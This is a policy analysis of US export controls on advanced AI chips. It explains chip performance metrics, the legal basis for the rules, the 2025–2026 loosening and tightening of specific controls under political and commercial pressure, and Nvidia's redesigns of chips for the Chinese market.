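# Designing AI Chip Export Controls to Withstand Political and Commercial Pressure

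## What compute controls are and why they have to last

Compute controls are rules that limit access to advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, or computing power rented from others. The United States has the largest set. From 2018 it restricted sales of chip technology to particular Chinese companies, especially Huawei, and in October 2022 it added limits on selling whole classes of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China as a whole. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists the stated aims as slowing China's progress in advanced chips and AI, especially for military use, and preserving the American lead.

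A second argument for the controls, less tied to China, is that very capable AI may be dangerous if many actors have it, and chips are easier to withhold than ideas. Under either argument, controls work only while they remain in force, and the United States has repeatedly loosened and retightened its controls since 2025.

### From lithography machine to cloud account

Nvidia's H100 is a convenient example because its specifications are public and the H200, which the US now allows into China case by case, uses the same processor with more and faster memory.

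Production depends first on lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. ASML of the Netherlands leads this market, ahead of Nikon and Canon of Japan, and is the only seller of the newest type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can still make advanced chips if the factory patterns the same layer several times. Etching and deposition tools, which carve and add material between exposures, come largely from American and Japanese firms. The Dutch, Japanese and American governments can each refuse exports of this equipment. Refusals matter because China's own lithography industry meets only about 1 per cent of the country's needs, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. They also hurt the seller, since ASML earned 27 per cent of its 2025 revenue in China.

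Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States but owns no factory, so TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. Two governments can interrupt production. Taiwan's government has direct authority over TSMC, and the US government claims authority because TSMC uses American tools and software. In 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips to Chinese customers, after Huawei had used other design firms as fronts to have TSMC make its Ascend chips.

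The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export rules. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories to presume that any sufficiently advanced chip they make is a controlled data-centre chip. A factory can rebut this presumption with a statement of the chip's performance from an approved designer, or in some cases by attesting that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). In November 2026 BIS removed some of these options for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

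The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. HBM holds a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, while the model runs, so the memory typically limits how large a model can be and how fast it can answer. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most HBM, and the American firm Micron makes the rest. The South Korean government could therefore refuse too. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added its own controls on HBM for China, which also cover memory made in South Korea.

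Once TSMC or a packaging firm has joined processor and memory, the H100 is an ordinary export item, small enough to resell. A government can block its sale to the first buyer or its re-export to the next, but enforcement gets harder each time the chip changes owners. BIS now requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Chips for American companies' operations in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

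A developer can also rent chips instead of owning them. A Chinese company with a cloud account can use H100s in another country without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence when an exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's reading of the rule, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones.

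Controlling chips no longer controls who can use a model once it has been trained, because the model is a file and anyone who obtains its weights can run it on far fewer chips than its training took. A January 2025 rule put a licence requirement on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the November 2026 rule removed it.

### How a US export control works

Nearly all of this rests on one statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiry date. The statute, codified in the U.S. Code as *Export Control Reform* (2019), directs the president to control exports of goods, software and technology, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It assigns the detailed work to the Commerce Secretary, who carries it out through BIS.

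BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. AI chips are under 3A090. For each item, BIS decides which destinations need a licence, which is the licence requirement. It separately sets a licence policy, the standard officials use to judge applications. The policy can be outright denial, a presumption of denial (officials refuse unless there is a strong reason not to), or case-by-case review. A change in licence policy can turn a near-ban into steady trade even if the chip stays on the list with the same licence requirement.

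The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to supply them. A business can escape this restriction through a change in corporate structure. Huawei, for example, sold its Honor phone business in November 2020, BIS did not list the new company, and Honor resumed dealing with American suppliers.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the US also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. BIS used the rule in 2020 against any firm, anywhere, that used American tools to make chips for Huawei, and has since extended it to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment more broadly. Without it, Washington could still restrict Nvidia but would have much less authority over chips made in Taiwan or memory stacks made in Korea.

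Very little of this is in the statute. ECRA contains no performance threshold for AI chips, no requirement for a licence to export them to China, and no licence policy. BIS can change all three quickly by regulation because ECRA exempts export rules from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally makes agencies publish a proposal, take comments and defend the result in court. The president has to notify two congressional committees in advance and explain the change, but the committees cannot stop it.

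The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shows how little is needed. With it BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, subject to conditions such as a cap on volume. The change took effect on the day of publication. The same freedom works in the other direction: the November 2026 rule on rented computing also came in without prior comment. Nor does BIS always hold the pen. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule. (US regulations now say "Super Intelligence" where they used to say "Artificial Intelligence", after an executive order.)

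ECRA also lets BIS tell a single company by letter, without issuing a public rule, that a given export needs a licence. In late May 2025 BIS used this power to require licences for exports of chip-design software to China, and it withdrew the requirement about five weeks later.

Congress has written tighter instructions for some exports. ECRA requires a licence for exports that could add significantly to the military potential of any country that the Secretary of State has found to support terrorism repeatedly. Congress must receive 30 days' notice before such a licence is issued, and the president cannot lift the finding without first reporting to Congress. AI chips have no comparable protection, although *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed by 3 December 2026 to attach three chip bills to the annual defence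 bill.

ECRA's opening statement of policy directs officials to protect military superiority, but also to use export controls only after full consideration of the effect on the American economy. An administration that wants to loosen controls can therefore cite the act about as easily as one that wants to tighten them.

### How the rules measure a chip

The chip rules turn on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

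TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of times per second, in trillions, that a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, which is the basic step in AI arithmetic. The formula multiplies by 2 because datasheets count that step as two operations. Multiplying by bit length keeps a maker from gaining or losing by its choice of number format, since a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score either way. If the formats give different scores, the highest counts.

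For the H100, NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a trick for skipping zeros, and the speed without it is half as high. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts only the speed without it, so:

TPP = (1,979 ÷ 2) × 16 = 15,832

The 8-bit figure in the same datasheet, 3,958, leads to an identical result.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor dies in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, by the table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, which gives:

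Performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The version of the control list that BIS published in February 2025 puts a data-centre chip in the top tier if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more. The H100 meets both tests.

The density test is meant to catch small chips that a buyer could wire together. If an H100 were cut into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of 3,958, under the 4,800 line, but its density would still be 19.4, so all four would remain controlled. To stay under both top-tier limits with a TPP just short of 4,800, a designer would need about 811 square millimetres of silicon, almost the whole H100 die, for less than a third of its performance. That chip would still fall into a lower tier, which needs a licence for fewer countries. If the H100 were cut into ten, however, each piece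 would have a TPP of 1,583, too low for either tier.

Neither number measures memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its faster memory makes it better for many jobs. The January 2026 rule therefore set a limit on memory bandwidth in addition to its TPP limit of 21,000.

### The proliferation argument

The official case for these rules is about rivalry with one country, while the proliferation argument is about how many states, companies or groups can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. AGI proliferation is the spread of that ability to more of them. The concern is that a careless or malicious developer could build a version that does grave harm well beyond its own borders.

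The chance of a disaster would grow with the number of developers. If, to take an invented figure, each developer independently had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n developers. That is about 14 per cent with three developers and 64 per cent with twenty. Real developers are not independent, since they copy each other's safety methods and mistakes, but the chance still rises as long as each new developer adds some risk of its own. A larger field also makes any agreement to slow down harder to reach and police.

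Compute is the natural place to limit AI development because training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which are physical goods that come through the few companies described above. Algorithms are harder to limit because they spread through papers and people. The Bureau of Industry and Security asserted in January 2025 that frontier AI needs advanced chips for their processing power. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, quotes Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, who calls the lack of such chips the "central bottleneck" that keeps China from overtaking the United States in AI. Pottinger was arguing for tighter controls, but some Chinese AI scientists have described the shortage similarly.

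A chip control can delay a determined state's progress towards AGI, but nobody claims it can prevent it for ever. The delay is valuable only if people use it for safety research, defences or agreements among the few leading developers. If those developers spend it racing each other, the case for controls is much weaker. Today's controls also do nothing to reduce the number of developers in the United States or to stop the theft of a finished model.

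Controls have to last because delay matters most in the years when AGI is first within reach. If a control lapses before then, the buyers it held back can stock up, and nobody can recall a chip after delivery. By Khawam's account, the cap in the January 2026 rule would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. One year of sales at the cap would therefore roughly triple China's supply of new AI chips.

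A control that lapses early may be worse than no control at all. Export controls give the target country a reason to build its own chip industry, and in December 2025 China began requiring its chip factories to source at least half of their equipment domestically. If the controls then lapse, the target has both the imports and the new industry. The weight of this argument is debatable, because China set out to build a complete chip industry in 2014, years before the US controls, and would probably have continued without them.

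### What "durable" means

The durability of a control is how long it keeps its practical effect despite pressure from governments and companies and changes in technology. This can be much shorter than the time the rule stays on the books.

Repeal is the most visible way for controls to weaken. It includes outright deletion and any formal loosening, such as a higher threshold, a broader exception or a softer licence policy. Outsiders can usually see it because BIS has to publish a rule, except when it acts through letters to single companies.

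A control can be weakened without changing its text if the government does not enforce it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded it only in November 2026. In the eighteen months between, companies were unsure which parts of the rule still applied. Licensing can weaken controls less visibly. BIS reportedly approved licences worth more than $100 billion for exports to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, while both were on the Entity List, though actual shipments may have been smaller. ECRA keeps licence applications and decisions confidential unless the Commerce Secretary chooses to release them, so the public cannot easily tell how strict the policy is, although committees of Congress can ask for the records.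 Staff shortages can also weaken enforcement, and CSIS describes "massive staff departures" at BIS.

The third way a control can fail is by becoming irrelevant. Officials still enforce it, but it no longer stops what it was meant to stop. After the October 2022 limits, Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. Neither company had to break a rule. Cheaper training, domestically made chips and rented computing power can make a control irrelevant in the same way.

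Protecting against one of these losses can make another more likely. Putting a threshold into a statute makes repeal harder, but it does not give BIS more inspectors, and it can tie the agency to an outdated number. Under the January 2026 version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the three bills now attached to the defence bill, the chip thresholds would hold for at least 24 months once the administration had sent Congress a required AI strategy, and changing them after that would take the agreement of several agencies.

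## Who pushes against the controls, and when they have given way

In 2025 the US government introduced three new controls on chips or their buyers, then dropped or suspended each within about four months. In December it also agreed to loosen a fourth, in place since October 2022. The people who pressed for these changes wanted different things and tried to influence different decisions, so a design that protects one decision can leave another open to pressure.

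### Where each pressure acts

The president decides whether a control is open to bargaining. BIS can rewrite the chip rules without a vote in Congress, so loosening them is a convenient concession in trade talks. Earlier administrations generally held that national-security controls should not be traded, and Khawam describes the changes since 2025 as a break with that position. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, made the same complaint during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The White House replied that the Biden administration had let critical technology flow overseas. Nvidia did sell chips to China under Biden, but those chips fell below the limits, and Schumer was objecting to the bargaining.

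A president can also give way by doing nothing, because a trade blacklist weakens if the government doesn't add new companies as they appear. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that lawmakers have criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick because the administration refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist.

Cabinet members may also disagree over chip exports. China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) mentions reported differences between Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the Senate Banking Committee planned to question them together. The Treasury's part in the November 2026 rule on rented computing showed that the department that issues a rule may not be the one that decided on it.

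Companies try to influence licence decisions at BIS and bills in Congress. In September 2026, trade groups whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google asked congressional leaders to keep a chip-tracking bill out of the defence bill. The companies' interests differ because chipmakers profit from sales to China, while American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips.

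China can press the United States to loosen its controls by withholding materials that American factories need. Allied governments decide on their own licences, and they can undercut an American control by not matching it. The Dutch government has objected on ASML's behalf to a bill that would extend US controls to equipment makers in countries that decline to act.

Scandals mainly affect Congress, usually pushing it towards tighter rules. Members who would otherwise have let a bill die quietly become embarrassed to oppose it.

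### Four controls that gave way

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office in January 2025. The rule gave close allies almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, capped sales to most other countries and continued to bar sales to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Nvidia attacked it at once. Poland and some other capped countries objected to being ranked below their neighbours. BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before exporters had to comply with its main requirements. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted large numbers of chips.

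Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for China to fit under the existing limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell it there, which amounted to a ban. Nvidia was left with stock it could not easily sell elsewhere, and Huang lobbied against the restriction. In July the administration said it would approve sales. Lutnick told CNBC that month that the change was part of a deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets, so the case involved trade bargaining as well as commercial pressure.

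The H200 decision went further because it allowed the sale of chips that the United States had barred from China since October 2022. Trump announced it in December 2025, and BIS wrote it into a rule the following month, with conditions on volume and customers. David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto adviser, justified it with reasoning close to Nvidia's own. BIS granted licences in May 2026.

The last of the four, known as the Affiliates Rule, extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Until then, a subsidiary with its own name and legal identity could often buy what its parent could not. The rule would not have covered Honor, which Huawei had sold outright, but it would have closed the cheaper route of setting up a new subsidiary. BIS published it on 30 September 2025 and suspended it on 10 November.

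| Control | Who pressed | What changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Nvidia and other exporters; governments in the capped group | BIS declined to enforce it in May 2025 and rescinded it in November 2026 | 4 months until BIS gave it up, 22 months on paper; its main requirements never applied |
| Ban on H20 sales to China, April 2025 | Nvidia; China, in trade talks | The administration agreed in July 2025 to allow sales | 3 months |
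| Presumption of denial for H200-class chips, October 2022 | Nvidia; advisers who favoured sales | Trump allowed sales in December 2025; BIS changed the rule in January 2026 | 38 months to the announcement |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | China, with rare-earth controls | BIS suspended it in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 | 6 weeks |

A change of party does not explain this pattern, since the Trump administration both imposed and abandoned two of the four controls. The age of the controls may explain some of it. A new control takes away sales that a company has already planned for, which gives the company a strong, immediate reason to fight it. By 2025, by contrast, Nvidia had gone without legal H100 sales to China for more than two years. However, these four controls were picked because they gave way, and others have held so far. For example, BIS has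 not loosened its policy on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200.

The dates in the rules can also be misleading. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed on the books long after BIS had abandoned it. By contrast, the formal restriction on the H200 ended, but Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Much of the remaining restraint came from Beijing, for reasons relevant to the argument about dependence below.

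### Rare earths against the Entity List

Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets, motors and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. China put export controls on some of them in April 2025, during a tariff fight, and widened the controls sharply in October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The October expansion came nine days after BIS published the Affiliates Rule. Trump and Xi agreed a truce when they met at the end of that month. China then suspended the October expansion and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, each for a year.

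China had used minerals this way before. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, it announced that it would in principle stop exporting goods related to gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and arms makers use these minerals. China suspended that measure too in November 2025.

When the year was up, the two governments renewed the arrangement together. Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that they formalised the extension shortly before another expected meeting between Trump and Xi. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule out of force until 10 January 2027. BIS filed it four days before the first suspension ran out, gave no reason for the extension, and left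 the public comments on the original rule for a later rulemaking. China's suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony measure now runs to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

The Affiliates Rule is suspended and will come back into force in January unless BIS acts again. This is better for the control than repeal would have been, because officials have to act to keep the rule suspended. But each expiry date also gives Beijing another chance to ask for something. If the two sides keep renewing the suspension for a few months at a time, companies on the Entity List can keep buying through subsidiaries for years, even though the rule technically exists.

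China's retaliation worked because it hit a part of the American economy that had nothing to do with the Entity List. A carmaker short of magnets has a strong reason to call the White House, even if it has no interest in Chinese subsidiaries. Better drafting of the Affiliates Rule would not have changed that, but stockpiles or other sources of magnets might have given the administration time to wait.

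### The Nvidia affair of November 2026

In early November 2026, reports appeared of a relationship between Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies, and suspect Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. Huang resigned on 12 November.

Nvidia's board rejected Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO on 17 November, then reinstated him on 23 November. In between, Trump campaigned for him in public and in private (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pulls off an unlikely comeback*). Trump said afterwards that his administration had assured Nvidia there were no national-security concerns about the return. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he told CNBC (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

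Congress moved the other way. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was developing to limit chip exports to China. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

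At the hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The same day, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three of the bills to the defence bill.

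### Does a control won through a scandal last longer?

Congress had made most of its progress on new chip bills before the scandal became public. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 and a chip-tracking bill by 42 to 0 in March. By September, Republicans had agreed to put a set of chip bills into the defence package. The scandal seems to have removed some of the last resistance and made it harder to drop the measures quietly, as negotiators had done a year earlier with the GAIN AI Act. That helps the bills pass, but a law passed in anger can still be weak a few years later.

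The best precedent is encouraging for supporters of the controls. In the late 1990s, after allegations that American satellite makers had helped China to improve its rockets, Congress reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved them from Commerce to the stricter licensing system at the State Department. The president could not reverse this on his own, and Congress gave the authority back only in the defence bill for 2013, about fourteen years later. But the law covered satellites bound for friendly countries as well as China, and American manufacturers, who blamed it for lost business, campaigned against it until Congress relented.

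That control lasted because it was in a statute with no end date. Regulations that follow a scandal don't have that protection. For example, BIS's rule on rented computing took effect a week after Huang resigned, and BIS could withdraw it as quickly as any other rule.

The proposed statute falls somewhere between the two. According to Faisal, it would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If that period starts when the president signs in December 2026, the minimum ends in June 2028, about seven months before his term does. Eighteen months is longer than three of the four controls in the table held in practice, but less than half as long as the H200 policy lasted as an ordinary regulation. A supporter could reasonably answer that the H200 policy had a president who favoured it for most of that time, and this ban would not. Much depends on whether, after the 18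 months, the ban continues unless somebody ends it or ends unless somebody renews it.

Trump may well have to sign the defence bill with the chip measures in it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that the president wants its military spending too much to veto it over chips. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass as high as 65 per cent. He expected a bargain in which Trump gets Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers get more control over chip exports. That bargain would give the White House little reason to enforce the new law vigorously.

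The president's position has not visibly changed, and he would still appoint the people who apply any new statute. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) quotes remarks to Politico in which Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Banking Committee, acknowledged that his party's interest might fade under pressure from Trump. He still expected Warren and a number of Republicans on the committee to keep pressing Nvidia. Hearings and subpoenas can make lax enforcement uncomfortable, but they depend on a handful of senators staying interested.

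A ban on Blackwell sales is also a poor match for the allegations about Megaspeed, which concern smuggling that was already illegal. The ban would mostly turn an existing refusal into law, while the chip-tracking bill deals with smuggling more directly. If smuggled chips keep turning up in China after the ban passes, opponents will say it has failed, even though it was never aimed at smugglers.

A scandal is a good time to pass an export control, but it gives little reason to expect the control to last. The satellite law stayed in place after the anger behind it faded because of its legal form, and a chip law would have to rely on its legal form too.

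### The case for selling

The people who want looser controls have a serious argument, and designers of controls should expect to meet it again under other presidents.

Chinese AI companies that cannot buy chips from Nvidia buy them from Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic firms, and that money pays for the next generation of Chinese chips. These customers also report faults and help to fix them. As Khawam presents his view, Sacks thinks overly strict controls have already helped Chinese chipmakers gain market share and deprived American companies of revenue that could have gone into research.

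Software makes the effect stronger. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to another is slow and expensive. As long as Chinese developers stay on CUDA, their work adds to the value of an American platform. A ban forces them to switch. Once they have, lifting the ban will not bring all of them back, and they may take their tools and models, tuned for Chinese chips, into markets in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Even a short ban could therefore do lasting damage.

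Sales also preserve leverage, because a threat to cut off supply works only on a customer that still needs American chips. They can also be limited to less advanced chips. Huang (2026) told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology and that America should get the most advanced chips first and in the greatest numbers. Allowing the H200 while refusing Blackwell fits that principle. Huang has also said that Chinese products can now do much of what Nvidia's chips do, so a ban would give up the world's largest semiconductor market for little gain in security.

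### What the critics answer, and what Beijing did

Supporters of sales assume that Chinese chipmakers are short of customers, while critics say they are short of factories. Huawei's chips perform worse than Nvidia's and Chinese plants can make fewer of them, while Chinese firms have expressed demand for millions of chips. If Huawei can already sell everything it produces, an Nvidia chip sold in China adds to the country's computing power and takes little business from Huawei. In January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at 20 per cent at most, mainly because of the lack of compute.

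This reply does not fully answer the case for selling, because even a sold-out Huawei gains when developers learn its software, and the shortage of factories may ease in a few years. But it does mean that the two sides disagree partly about timing. Selling brings influence over a market in the 2030s but gives China more computing power now. Anyone who thinks the next few years are the critical ones for AGI should consider that a bad trade.

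Critics also doubt that Washington can control what happens to the chips after a sale. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security found that the customer certifications in the January 2026 rule would be hard to verify, because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. Some likely buyers also have military links. The US Defense Department, for example, lists Tencent as a Chinese military company. Nvidia says the Chinese military has not bought its chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that no policy could be permissive and enforceable and still protect national security, and he favoured denying China all AI chips.

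Beijing's conduct is the best available test of the theory that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American suppliers. After Washington reopened H20 sales in July 2025, the Chinese government directed companies not to buy them, citing security. When Trump approved the H200 that December, Beijing called emergency meetings and told large technology companies to pause their orders. It later gave some of them conditional approval, while reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. If Beijing sets the ratio of foreign to domestic chips its companies buy, it also decides how dependent they are, and American sellers have little say in it.

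Chinese officials and industry figures have been open about why China imports chips. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". McGuire and AJ Kourabi, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, think Beijing's hesitation to buy American chips is partly tactical, a way to protect Chinese chipmakers while holding out for better American chips. Whether or not they are right, this does not help the case for selling. If they are right, Beijing would buy in quantity if the offer improved, and would use the chips to catch up. If they are wrong and Beijing means to do without American chips, Washington has little dependence to preserve.

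Defenders of sales can fairly reply that Washington undermined the test of their theory by banning the H20 in April and allowing it in July. No sensible buyer would build a business on a supplier that might be cut off again within months. This is probably right about the H20, but it also exposes a problem with the theory that sales keep China dependent. China will depend on American chips only if it trusts that supply will continue, and that dependence is useful to Washington only if Washington might cut off the supply. A private customer might overlook this for a better product, but the Chinese government is unlikely to after watching the United States cut off Huawei.

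Critics warned of a rush of H200s, but that has not happened either, and Chinese buyers have so far taken few. This is weak evidence that the looser policy is safe, because Beijing made the decision to hold back and can reverse it. If it does so when the chips matter most, orders could arrive faster than Washington can rewrite the rule.

So the dependence argument is a weak reason to sell advanced chips to China in quantity, but a much stronger reason not to impose bans and then lift them, as with the three-month ban on the H20.

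### What a design must withstand

A control meant to last until AGI is within reach would have to survive at least the following:

- A president who wants to trade it away, possibly the same one who introduced it, acting with a few days' notice or none.
- Retaliation through an unrelated product, aimed at American industries with no interest in chips, and repeated every time a truce expires.
- A chipmaker with unsold stock and direct access to the White House. The pressure is likely to be greatest in the first few months.
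- Officials who leave the rule alone but stop enforcing it, or stop adding new companies to its lists.
- Allied governments that protect their own suppliers.
- A period in which China buys little and the control looks unnecessary, followed by large orders as soon as the control has gone.
- The end of the scandal or crisis that got it passed, by which time its sponsors may have moved on and the companies it restricts will still be lobbying.

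## Choosing limits that cannot be designed around or quickly outgrown

An export control that survives political pressure can still fail if chipmakers design around its limits or if progress in AI makes those limits too generous. Drafters can choose from four main kinds of limit, and most rules combine them.

### Four kinds of limit

A performance threshold restricts every chip above a stated speed. Officials can enforce it fairly easily because a laboratory can test a chip. Chipmakers get around it by selling chips just below the threshold, and buyers do so by ordering more of those chips.

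A quantity cap limits how many chips, or how much total processing power, a country can buy. It comes closest to limiting what matters for training a large model, which depends more on total computing power than on the speed of any one chip. But smuggled and rented chips aren't counted, and the cap can have little effect if its baseline is generous.

A fixed-lag rule allows sales of chips that are a set distance behind the newest. Huang's principle that America should get the best chips first is a loose version of it. Such a rule constrains buyers less than it seems to. Nvidia's B200, the main Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, against 15,832 for the H200. A Chinese company restricted to H200s therefore needs about 2.3 of them to match each B200, along with more electricity and cabling, which raises its costs but does not stop it. The limit also loosens without any new decision, because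 a one-generation rule would allow sales of Blackwell as soon as its successor counted as the newest.

In August 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, proposed setting the threshold slightly above the best chip that China can make in volume. Officials would then have to agree on what Chinese factories can make, and Nvidia would have a strong incentive to rate Huawei highly, because a higher estimate would let it sell better chips to China.

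A ban on particular buyers is easy to evade through front companies, as Huawei did at TSMC. In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders write that a single front, Sophgo, probably supplied Huawei with nearly three million chips. They also cite a study of Chinese military contracts, in which nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts were civilian firms reporting no state ownership. A ban on a whole country removes the need to sort buyers, but buyers there can still smuggle chips through third countries or rent them abroad. Chipmakers also lose the most sales under such a ban, so they lobby hardest against it.

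### The chips Nvidia made for China

Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned its chips to fit under American limits. The table includes the H100 for comparison. Link speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and memory bandwidth is how fast it reads its own memory, both measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s).

| Chip | Reached China | TPP | Performance density | Link speed | Memory bandwidth | A licence was necessary at |
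|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Not legally | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | |
| A800 | Late 2022 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | About 2,000 | TPP of 4,800 and link speed of 600 |
| H800 | 2023 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | TPP of 4,800 and link speed of 600 |
| H20 | 2024 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | TPP of 2,400 and density of 1.6, or TPP of 1,600 and density of 3.2 |

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both the TPP limit and the link-speed limit. Nvidia therefore cut the link speed of the A100, its flagship before the H100, from 600 to 400 GB/s to make the A800, and that of the H100 from 900 to 400 GB/s to make the H800. Slower links slow training when thousands of chips work on one model together, but the processors kept their full speed, and good engineers can recover part of the loss in software.

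BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the limit on link speed and adding one on performance density. Nvidia then did the reverse, cutting processing power and keeping the fast links. The H20's die is the size of the H100's, but the chip delivers only 15 per cent of the H100's processing power. Switching off most of a large die lowers both TPP and density, and the H20 came in 1.3 per cent under the TPP limit. Nvidia also gave it more memory bandwidth than the H100, which suited it to running models, where memory usually limits speed.

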